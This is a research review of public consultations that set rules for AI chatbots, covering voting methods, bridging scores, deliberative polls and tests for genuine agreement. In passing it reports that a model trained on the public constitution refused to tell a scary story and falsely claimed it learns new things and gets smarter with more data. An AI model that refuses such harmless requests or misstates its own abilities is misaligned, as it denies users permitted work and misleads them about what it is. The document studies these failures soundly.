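In an invented example, 1,000 people, 700 in group A and 300 in group B, vote on two statements about what a chatbot should do when a teenager asks about sex.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Total votes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should act in young people's best interests | 88% | 88% | 880 | 0.77 |
| The AI should explain contraception to a 15-year-old who asks | 97% | 68% | 883 | 0.66 |

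The specific statement has more votes and majority support in both groups, but it falls below the cut-off of 0.723, so only the vague one enters the constitution.

Most people in group A think a 15-year-old's best interests include getting accurate information, while many in group B think they include talking to a parent first. People in both groups can sincerely vote for a vague statement about her best interests, but the model still has to decide what those interests are when a 15-year-old asks it a question.

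The bridging rule penalises division between the groups. Vague wording is one way to avoid division, but specific rules can also pass if people in both groups want them. For example, the public constitution tells the model to discourage self-harm and to reject responses that show users how to harm themselves.

### Why the list can't show that the groups agree

Suppose the two groups' opinions were unrelated, and each group's support for a statement was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance that the product of the two figures exceeds a cut-off c would be 1 − c + c ln c, or about 4% for a cut-off of 0.723. Around 12 of the 275 statements would pass. The researchers could then publish a constitution of a dozen principles, each with at least 72% support in both groups, even though the groups' opinions were unrelated.

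The selection therefore guarantees agreement on the chosen list, so the evidence has to come from the whole pool. Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70 across all 275 statements, or about 84% support in each group, which is far more than unrelated groups would produce. This is good evidence that participants mostly agreed about the statements they saw. But moderation had already removed three quarters of the submissions, and people who click "agree" out of habit raise every score.

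Because the median was below the cut-off, at least 138 of the 275 statements were left out of the constitution. The researchers give six examples. Four had little support overall, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should not give advice". The remaining two split the groups. One would have the AI put the common good ahead of individual rights and preferences, and the other would have it put individual liberty and personal responsibility ahead of collective welfare.

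Both of these were seeds, so the paper gives no example of a statement written by the public that divided the two groups, nor does it say how many there were. The researchers have released the votes, so anyone who wants to know how much the groups disagreed could start by counting them.

The finished constitution contains separate principles about encouraging the common good and respecting human autonomy. Both passed, probably because neither mentions the other value. The bridging rule removed the two seed statements, which were among the few that required people to rank these values.

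### What the public's list changed

Anthropic's constitution has 58 principles and borrows from documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. By the researchers' count, about half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public constitution gives more attention to objectivity and to people with disabilities, and over half of its principles encourage good behaviour rather than discourage bad behaviour. It lacks some of Anthropic's cautions, such as the one against appearing to have medical authority.

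The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. They hired people to chat with two models at a time and choose the better response, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
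| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The abstract describes the models as equivalent on all of these. On harmlessness, however, raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution. Its 22-point lead was barely statistically significant and corresponds to winning about 53% of the time.

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. That fits the public's principles, but some of the test's questions give too little information to answer, so a model may score well just because it is reluctant to give opinions. The public model was more reluctant, and its answers to questions from US opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, from very conservative to very liberal. Rules chosen by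 the public can have this effect because people can want a chatbot to keep out of politics even when it might have taken their side.

The researchers also published pairs of responses to prompts they had designed to bring out differences between the two models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model responded that it wasn't, while the other model responded that it had no view. The public's preference for facts improved the answer in this case.

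Two other pairs show how loosely worded principles can have unintended effects. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model trained on it refused to tell a very scary story about death. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary were probably thinking of threats or robots, not ghost stories. The constitution also favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied, "Absolutely!" and claimed that it became smarter with more data. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge didn't change between conversations. The principle seems to have encouraged a misleading answer, even though the constitution also includes several principles about honesty.

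### The charge of vagueness

Klingefjord and colleagues object that public votes on rules reward vague statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing". The public constitution includes rules to choose the response that is "most acceptable", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that "has the most good qualities", though it doesn't include their example.

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Alignment* that deciding which response has the most good qualities is itself a moral judgement, so a principle this vague moves the power to set norms away from the public. They add that it is hard to predict how training on such principles will change a model.

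The usual reply is that language models have already learned a great deal about what people mean by "good". *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that a few general principles about benefiting humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. The paper's own tests give some support to both sides.

They collected 185 principles, including the 20 public statements from Collective Constitutional AI with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. Llama 3, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, then used each principle to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations where the preferred response was recorded. The average principle matched the recorded preference 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the conversations about being helpful, one of the vaguest principles,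 "Choose the response that provides the better answer", matched the recorded preference 68.5% of the time.

General principles can therefore steer a model, but the words "better answer" don't specify what makes an answer better. The model must have learned that in earlier training, so people who vote for such a principle are mostly approving whatever the model already does.

In a second test, Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had another model judge whether it followed each one better than an untrained version did. A win rate of 50% would mean the training made no difference.

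| Principle, as the researchers label it | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | 63% |
| Medical Advisory Caution | 62% |
| Average of all 58 | 46% |
| Friendly Response | 26% |
| Humanity First | 25% |
| Ethical Sensitivity | 23% |

The model improved on clear rules about what to avoid and got worse on abstract, positive ones. The researchers had trained it on conversations in which users often asked for something harmful, and a refusal rarely sounds friendly, so the result might differ with other training data. They also used a single small model as the judge. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a problem for public constitutions, because the public's list is mostly positive and the trained model followed positive principles worst. In the first test, by contrast, positive wording raised by 27% the odds that a principle picked the response people preferred.

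### Later consultations

Several other teams have asked the public how AI models should behave. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues wrote policies for AI assistants from structured online discussions. A year later, some of the same researchers used similar discussions for *Chain of Alignment*, which covered mental health. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's document describing how its models should behave.

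| Project | Sample | Question | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Do you agree with this rule for a chatbot? | 75-point margin on the median statement | Left out of the constitution, with six examples published |
| Collective dialogues | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans per policy | Do you support this policy on medical advice, vaccines or wars? | 75% to 81% overall, at least 70% in every demographic group | The method has no step for issues without consensus |
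| Chain of Alignment | About 600 Americans and 7 experts | Do you support these objectives for mental health conversations? | 96% to 98% | Objectives with too little support dropped, conflicts left to future work |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of these four responses is best? | About 80% match with a model's reading of the Spec | Disagreement among participants left to future work |

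The percentages aren't comparable, because they answer different questions. The higher figures tend to go with the more abstract questions.

### Policies from collective dialogues

For each of their policies, Konya and colleagues began with 250 to 300 people on Remesh, a platform where participants read about an issue, answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Each participant votes on only some of the answers, and the software estimates the missing votes. GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into draft clauses, and the researchers chose among them. Experts improved the draft, a second group of the public criticised it, and a third group of 1,000 voted on the final text. The process took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

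The team used a different bridging rule, which scores each answer by its support in the demographic group that likes it least. The groups include political parties and religions, so the researchers can report support among Democrats and Republicans, which Huang and colleagues can't. At least 72% of each party, and of independents, supported all three policies, even the one on vaccines.

The separate final vote is the best feature of the design, because the 1,000 people who voted had not picked the clauses. But they had no rival policy to choose, and before the vote the researchers showed them arguments that earlier participants had given for and against the proposed policy.

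Clauses that required the assistant to do something specific often got less support than the policy as a whole. In the medical policy, 81% supported always making clear that the AI isn't a doctor. But only 65% wanted it to give approved instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR after directing the user to emergency services, and 64% supported a ranked list of which medical sources to trust.

Some of the agreement in the earlier rounds also looks unreliable. In one set of answers about vaccines on which doctors disagree, 55% of participants agreed that the AI should rely heavily on official health bodies, and 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic entirely. If both figures are right, at least 10% agreed with both statements. Errors in the estimated votes may explain some of this overlap, and people's tendency to agree with whatever they are shown may explain the rest.

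Support for a whole policy also rose after participants had voted on its clauses one at a time. Konya and colleagues take this as basic evidence of deliberation. Reading a policy closely can change people's minds about it, but people who have just supported most of its clauses may also feel inconsistent if they reject the policy.

### Agreeing on aims instead of rules

Konya and colleagues explain the near-unanimity in *Chain of Alignment* by separating aims from predictions. Suppose Alice is judging a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, and she prefers the replies she thinks will help. Another judge wants the same thing but expects different replies to help. They rate the replies differently but state the same aim when asked.

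So the researchers asked the public only for aims, which they call normative objectives: outcomes to bring about, outcomes to avoid and values to respect. They kept objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive group. Seven mental health experts then helped write rules for the model and judged whether each rule would serve the objectives.

The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support, compared with 76% for a mental health policy developed with the earlier method. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from leaving predictions out. They write that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies".

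Filtering out the less popular objectives must also have helped, and the researchers describe no vote by a new sample on the sets that remained. Their main explanation is still plausible for mental health, where nearly everyone wants a suicidal person to live and the dispute is about what to say, but it is much less plausible for the girl considering an abortion. People on both sides could agree that she should feel supported and make a decision she won't regret. But the woman who told her "You would be committing murder" was disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong, not about what would make the girl happy.

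A survey could separate the two cases. It would ask people who support an objective but reject a rule whether they would accept the rule if experts showed that it achieved the objective. A yes would mean the disagreement was about facts, and a no would mean the objective left out something they care about.

Asking experts instead of the public doesn't settle the dispute either. The average rule scored 0.35 on a scale from −1 (every expert thinks the rule will hurt the objectives) to 1 (every expert thinks it will help all of them). Some of the gap below 1 is harmless, since a rule about crisis hotlines needn't affect an objective about privacy. But the link between the rules and the objectives is much weaker than the link between the objectives and the public.

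The rules did work for evaluating responses. When GPT-4o used them to grade 65 responses, its scores correlated closely with the experts' ratings (r = 0.84).

### Ranking real responses

OpenAI avoided vague wording by asking people to rank responses instead of asking them about rules. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

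To find out whether people agreed with the Model Spec, the company had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is a demanding test, because participants judged what a chatbot would write. But OpenAI concedes that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Such a model might match people's choices 80% of the time whatever document it was given. Repeating the test without the Spec, or with another company's rules, would show how much of the agreement is due to the Spec.

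OpenAI then looked for preferences that participants shared but the Spec did not reflect. A model proposed changes to the Spec, and a researcher separately proposed changes after reading participants' explanations. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the model had missed. After internal reviews, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It did not take the final wording back to the participants.

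### Who decides what happens to the rules

The company makes the final decision in all of these laboratory projects. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much power a public process has, from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where the public also controls when and how it is consulted. At level 1, the public informs a decision and the company interprets the answer as it likes. At level 2, the company must adopt the public's text unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance.

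Collective Constitutional AI fits level 1. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used the public's principles to train a research model and later used one of them for a model it released. OpenAI's study also fits level 1, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such consultations as a way to "help keep humanity in control". Participants who agreed to "help us pick rules" for a chatbot might have voted more carefully, and disagreed more, if they had expected the result to bind the company.

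The public constitution has also been used to evaluate models. For *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), researchers trained models on human ratings, aiming for a panel that resembled the US adult population, and then compared the models' responses using the constitution's 75 principles. They chose these principles because they come from people outside their own pool of raters. That is a sensible precaution, but a judge who has to say which response is "most worthwhile" must still largely decide what "worthwhile" means.

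*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests that countries building their own models should treat a constitution as a draft that people keep testing and revising. The draft would keep disagreements in the text by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined.

If these labels were applied to the 2023 vote, the rule against showing users how to harm themselves would probably count as settled, and the choice between the common good and individual liberty as contested. "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" would be underdetermined, since people agreed on the words without saying what they meant by them. A company would still have to decide how its model should act on a contested provision, but voters could see that the company had made that decision.

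## Checking whether agreement lasts, travels and survives its consequences

The studies of the moral graph, the Habermas Machine and the public constitution recorded agreement within hours or weeks, in one country at a time, among people who did not have to live with the result. None appears to have included a follow-up with the same people months later. Other researchers have run similar checks on moral choices, policy debates and written principles, and their results give a rough idea of how much agreement is likely to survive.

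### The same moral question on ten different days

A single vote is a poor record of what people think if their answers change from one day to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often that happens by asking people on Prolific which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

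People gave their usual answer 99% of the time on the pairs that almost everyone judged the same way, but 86% to 88% of the time on the three disputed pairs in the larger experiment. Only five of the 52 people in that experiment gave the same answer every time on all the repeated pairs.

Those rates are higher than they seem, because even someone who tossed a coin for all 20 repeats of a pair would give their less common answer only about 41% of the time. On disputed questions, participants were therefore roughly a third of the way from perfect consistency to tossing a coin.

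Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People took longer over the answers that didn't fit their usual pattern, and when asked to confirm their choice, they changed it less than 2% of the time. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal on the qualities they usually cared about.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers changed at rates of 6% to 20%, and more often on the harder pairs. Another thousand people started but dropped out or failed attention checks, so the rest were probably more careful than most people on a paid panel.

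Some participants relied on fewer and fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need people's reasons. The moral-graph interview collects reasons, so repeating it after two weeks could show more than the kidney studies did.

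Random wavering can't explain high agreement, because it pushes votes towards an even split. If 70% of people usually think value B is wiser, and everybody gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, the expected vote for B is 64%. But wavering does make the majority on an individual edge less reliable. Suppose nine of the 15 voters on an edge usually say yes and six usually say no. If researchers asked them again, the majority would disappear about one time in five. With a split of 12 to three, it would disappear about one time in 80. These figures assume that judging a story about someone's values is as hard as judging a disputed kidney case, which nobody has tested.

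### What remains after three months, or ten

Deliberative polls offer better evidence about whether people keep the views they reach through reflection. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. For America in One Room, 523 US registered voters did this at a Dallas hotel over a weekend in September 2019, while 844 others only answered the surveys. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of the 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats were most polarised, the two parties' average positions had moved closer on 20 by the end of the weekend.

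The researchers asked again ten months later. The average scores in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* run from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative:

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

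Less than a third of the shift on immigration and about a sixth of the shift on foreign policy remained. Only the small change on health lasted. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to disappear.

These averages show which way the whole sample moved, not how far apart the parties were. In the individual scores, people who started out conservative tended to move left during the weekend, and people who started out liberal tended to move right. By the following July, both groups had gone a good part of the way back.

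Their votes changed more than their policy views did. A year after the weekend, 60% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31% for Donald Trump, compared with 45% and 41% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, and found no sign that uneven drop-out explained the gap. A values study could have similar side effects, so a follow-up should ask about more than the statements people agreed on.

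Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter if changes of opinion fade after a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have heard the arguments. This is a fair defence of a one-off recommendation to a government, but it works less well for a moral graph, because a chatbot trained on the graph might advise people for years, including participants who have since gone back to their old views.

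Fading doesn't prove that the agreement was an artefact either. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter election campaign, and people can forget good reasons. So lasting agreement is stronger evidence for convergence than fading agreement is against it.

More of the change in opinion lasted after a later online event on voting rules, part of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*. Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions after they leave prison rose from 50% to 65% during the event, and was 58% three months later. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters at polling places rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for election audits rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there.

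The organisers write that the changes "largely persist", but on the first two proposals only about half of the change remained. They also list only the proposals where the change was still significant relative to the control group, so the average share that remained across all proposals is probably lower.

Smaller studies are mixed as well. *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll* (Hall, Wilson and Newman, 2011) reports that up to about 30% of participants in Idaho substantively changed their energy preferences, but many of the changes did not last. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* describes a six-day event on energy and climate, where opinions changed in two of five policy areas and those changes held six months later. A longer event may produce more durable changes, though two studies are too few to establish that.

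The Habermas Machine raised group agreement by about eight points within the session. If a third of that gain lasted, it would be less than three points, and a follow-up with a few hundred people would probably not detect it.

### When discussion narrows differences and when it doesn't

Answering a survey twice can bring people's answers closer together without any discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online deliberative polls held with Meta, in 2022 on the metaverse and in 2023 on generative AI. The control groups only filled in the surveys, yet the spread of their opinions consistently narrowed. The people who deliberated converged on some questions and diverged on others.

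Without a control group, some agreement that came from asking people twice would therefore look like an effect of the procedure. Tessler and colleagues found no such effect of asking twice in their comparison groups, but they counted which side people were on, so they would have missed people who moved towards the middle without changing sides.

The spread of opinions also can't show how people came closer. Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, with two possible results:

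| Person | Before | After: everyone drifts inwards | After: people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Bea | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Colm | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Dina | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Both discussions end with the scores 3, 4, 6 and 7, so a researcher who measured only the spread would call them equally successful. In the first, everyone moved halfway to the average, while in the second, Amir and Colm swapped sides.

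Goyal and colleagues distinguish the two cases with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of people. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. In the first discussion, all six pairs kept their order, so tau is 1. In the second, three kept it and three swapped, so tau is 0.

Tau was lower among the people who deliberated than in the control group on 97% of questions in the 2022 event and 93% in 2023. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this may show people reconsidering their views instead of drifting towards the middle. That is plausible, but confusion can also change people's order. The control group shows how much answers shift without deliberation, but not how much confusion several hours of argument might add. Tau would also stay at 1 if a new fact persuaded everyone equally, even though that fact could be a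 very good reason to change one's mind.

Transcripts from a third event, with 617 participants from US colleges, give some idea of what changes people's minds. Groups shifted towards the positions their members voiced most, and the link was stronger when speakers gave reasons. New information had no comparable effect. Even people who hadn't spoken on a topic tended to shift. Good reasons may have persuaded people, or they may have followed the majority they could hear, and the event had no control group to help separate these explanations.

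The results of deliberation also depend on who takes part. Goyal and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they talk to one another. They also cite a review of 80 papers, in which roughly half reported that deliberation increased polarisation and half reported a decrease.

Discussion can also help people make up their minds without bringing them to agree. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, support for joining the euro rose from 45% to 56% in a Danish deliberative poll in 2000, while opposition rose from 37% to 43%. Almost everyone who had been undecided picked a side. At least 20% of participants changed their minds more than once, so the result may also have depended on when the organisers polled them.

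People may also come to agree on what a dispute is about while still disagreeing about the answer. Suppose three people rank three things a chatbot could do for the girl considering an abortion: stay out of the decision, set out her options or recommend one. Paul prefers them in that order. Rosa most wants it to set out the options, then to recommend one, then to stay out. Sam most wants it to recommend one, then to stay out, then to set out the options.

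Two of the three prefer staying out to setting out the options, two prefer setting out the options to recommending, and two prefer recommending to staying out. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so none wins.

Now suppose that after talking, they all see the question as how far the chatbot should steer her. Sam still wants a recommendation, but listing the options is now his second choice because it is closer to a recommendation than the third alternative is. Listing the options beats each alternative by two votes to one, although Paul, Rosa and Sam still have different first choices.

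The philosopher Christian List and colleagues looked for this effect in data from deliberative polls in 2013. After deliberation, people's rankings fitted a shared line more closely, especially on less prominent issues, but agreement on the best option did not generally increase. Voters who agree only on what the question is about could also produce few cycles, so the near-absence of cycles in the moral graph may not be the sign of agreement about wisdom that the moral graph researchers take it to be.

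### Whether American and British answers travel

Each of the three main studies recruited people in only one country, the United States or the UK, so the results can't show whether people in Kenya or Indonesia would agree. The deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues studied covered 32 countries, but their analysis left out demographic and identity questions and doesn't show whether people from different countries ended up closer together. OpenAI's later ranking study covered 19 countries but included only people who could read English.

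Broad surveys suggest that people's general values are a weak guide to what they think of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data to sort 40,960 people in 24 country samples into 11 profiles, based on their wider values but not their views on AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable profile to 62.2% in the most favourable.

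Most of the disagreement was between people in the same profile. Profiles would matter most if half of all respondents were in the lowest and half in the highest, and even then they would account for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. Two people with similar values are almost as likely to disagree about AI as two people picked at random.

This is mildly encouraging for single-country studies, because a varied American sample probably includes people on both sides of most questions about AI. But a profile is not equivalent to a country, and whether AI is good for humanity is a much broader question than how a chatbot should advise a frightened teenager.

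The same value can also be linked to opposite attitudes in different groups. In one profile, people who leaned towards secular reasoning were more favourable to AI. In another, made up of people who trust institutions and join civic groups, there was only suggestive evidence that they were less favourable. If judgements about which value is wiser vary in the same way, an arrow that Americans draw from faith to personal conscience might run the other way elsewhere, even among people who recognise both values.

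People in different countries are likely to agree more easily on general rules than on specific ones, so a test in several countries needs questions on which people could plausibly differ. The Global Dialogues, an international consultation run by the Collective Intelligence Project, offer some. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* introduces a round about AI agents that make bookings, transfer money or negotiate for their users. People's views on whether an agent may negotiate as if it were the user could easily depend on local law and manners.

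To test whether a moral graph holds in another country, researchers could show the same pairs of values to separate samples in two countries. They would also need two samples from the same country, to see how much the votes differ by chance. With 100 voters per pair in each sample, they would usually detect a real difference between 50% support in one country and 70% in the other, but would usually miss one between 50% and 60%. They should also have bilingual readers check the translation of "wiser", since a word closer to "cleverer" or "more pious" would change the question.

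### From the principle to the reply

Klingefjord and colleagues want the target for an AI model to be legitimate, meaning that the people affected by the model should recognise and endorse its values. But those people see the values only through the model's replies.

Under one list of criteria in their paper, drawn from participants' answers, the chatbot should help a person find others in their life who have more wisdom and experience. A chatbot could do this by suggesting that the girl talk to her pastor, or to an aunt who had an abortion at the same age. Someone who voted for the value might welcome one suggestion and be appalled by the other.

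The Stanford event on voting rules gives a rough measure of how much agreement can shrink between an aim and a measure. At the end of the event, the same sample gave these answers:

| Statement | Support overall | Support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 92% | 90% |
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions on release from prison | 65% | 57% |
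| Let citizens register to vote online | 56% | 48% |

If the organisers had published only the first line, the two parties would have seemed to agree about access to voting. But the 36-point gap between the aim and online registration doesn't mean that people were insincere about the aim, because part of the dispute was about facts. The share of Republicans who thought that more ways to register would lead to more fraud fell from 57% to 41% over the event, so discussion seems to have helped with that part.

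People also differ about what a principle requires, even when its wording is fixed. For *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), researchers showed people a prompt, a list of principles and two AI-written replies. They asked people to judge only which reply followed the principles better, or whether the two were similar. They then compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the others who judged the same pair.

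| Test | Share who matched the most common answer |
|---|---|
| Principles held out from training | 70.7% |
| Finance | 52.2% |
| Medical | 73.0% |

Choosing at random among three answers would match the most common one about a third of the time, so people were reading the principles and often agreeing. But around three in ten answers differed from the most common one on the general and medical questions, and nearly half did on finance. True agreement is probably lower, because the researchers skipped any pair on which the other raters had no single most common answer.

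The experiment measures how differently people read the same wording. It can't show how many supporters of a rule would dislike its results, because these people had not voted for the principles.

Principles can also conflict with one another. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by whether the relevant principles on a list all favoured the same reply, whether they conflicted, or whether none of the principles really applied. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that a large portion of the data, more than one might expect, fell into the last two categories. Annotators sometimes chose against the principles even when the principles all agreed.

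If a dying man asks a chatbot how long he has left, a constitution's rule to be honest may conflict with its rule to choose the least scary reply, even though the public approved both. The people who rate the replies decide which rule takes priority, and the model learns that order from their ratings. In the data that Buyl and colleagues studied, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty.

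People may also have agreed less on the principles to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people agree that AI should respect autonomy, for instance, but many may be forming that opinion as they answer. The paper proposes forcing people to make trade-offs, to see whether their support for a principle predicts how they judge particular cases.

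Nobody appears to have published that test with the moral graph or the public constitution. It would be simple to run. Researchers would ask people whether a chatbot should be honest, and a week later show them two replies to the dying man, one frank and one gentle but evasive. If 95% endorsed honesty and only 60% of those people then preferred the frank reply, the 95% figure would be a poor guide to what people wanted from the chatbot. The week's delay would make people less likely to choose the frank reply only to be consistent.

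The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences. To measure how far, researchers could prompt a model with the finished graph and let participants use it for a month. They would make sure each person saw some replies that went against their own opening answer, then repeat the original question about whether the process was fair. For example, the woman who accepted a card "only with fellow Christians" would read a reply that encourages a Christian girl to consult her own conscience. If ratings fell mainly among people whose cards had lost, researchers should report the two groups separately, because an average would hide how many people on the losing side still accepted the result.

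## Tests that separate convergence from design artefacts

Suppose 80% of participants in a moral-graph study judge curiosity wiser than discipline. A researcher can say that people's values converge on curiosity only if five further claims are true, and each has a rival explanation that would produce the same 80%.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The answers express the participants' own judgments | People say yes out of habit or politeness | Make them choose between the two values |
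| 2. The judgments concern wisdom | People respond to a happy ending or a likeable narrator | Include a sham pair, where a coin toss picks the "wiser" value |
| 3. Another reasonable procedure would give the same judgments | The direction of the story, its writer or the choice of pairs settled the result | Reverse the stories, change the writers and publish every pair |
| 4. The judgments last | People drift back to their earlier views | Ask again weeks later |
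| 5. The judgments hold for other people | The result is peculiar to one sample | Repeat the vote with people who had no part in building the graph |

A result needs to pass all five tests to count as convergence. For example, a charming story might win sincere votes on which value is wiser, and those votes might last for months and recur in three countries, even though a story favouring the opposite value would have won just as many.

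The premises could also all be true if everybody already held the judgment. Convergence requires people to start out disagreeing, so a study needs a baseline of their initial views. A separate random group can provide one by judging which of the two cards is wiser without reading a story. The clearest sign of convergence would be if this group split about evenly, while people who read a story in either direction mostly chose the same value.

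### A protocol in eight steps

A computer can assign participants at random to different versions of a study, so one team could run most of these tests at once.

1. Randomly reversed stories. For each pair of values, half the readers get a story about someone who moves from A to B, and the other half get one about someone who moves from B to A. Writers follow the same instructions for both, including the length and the happy ending.
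2. Stories by different writers. Language models from at least two companies, and a few human writers, each write both directions. If the winning value changes with the writer, the agreement is an artefact.
3. A sham pair. The researchers take two values that are merely different, such as curiosity and a healthy family environment, and toss a coin to decide which one the story treats as wiser. The yes rate shows how much assent a well-told change of heart wins on its own. Some versions should give no reason for the change, because in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* advice swayed people even without an argument.
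4. Forced choice. Readers pick the wiser card, or "neither", instead of answering yes or no about a character. The cards appear in random order.
5. All items reported. The researchers publish the votes on every pair, including the ones they dropped. Klingefjord and colleagues omitted the contested 4% and also ignored the edges of their one cycle when they combined the graph, so the most troublesome pairs had no effect on which values won.
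6. Held-out groups. One set of participants builds the graph, and a different set votes on the finished arrows. Testing arrows on the votes that selected them flatters the graph, because some arrows made the cut by luck.
7. A delayed retest. The same people judge the same pairs again after at least two weeks. They should also judge a few pairs twice on the first day, as Keswani and colleagues had people do with six kidney cases in every session. Changes within a session measure wavering, and any extra change after two weeks measures drift.
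8. Registered hypotheses. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish the result they expect, the rule for drawing an edge, and the result they would accept as failure. This step comes last only because the document has to cover the other seven. It would have settled which of the moral graph's two published edge rules applied.

### Persuasion that lasts in both directions

An experiment by Teng and colleagues gives a reason not to treat lasting agreement, on its own, as a sign of reflection. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that the researchers had told to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for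 strictness if it was below 5.

| Cases | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The same kind of conversation moved people in opposite directions, and both changes remained two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing. With a delayed retest alone, researchers would have counted either shift as a stable judgment, so they need to combine it with the reversed stories.

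The experiment isn't quite a reversal test, because the starting rating decided the direction. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, because they are partly due to chance. The cases in the third row averaged close to the midpoint, so this drift would hardly show there. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random for each case would have made those analyses unnecessary. The sample was also small, and only 26 people had a case in the strict condition.

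### Changing the model or its instructions

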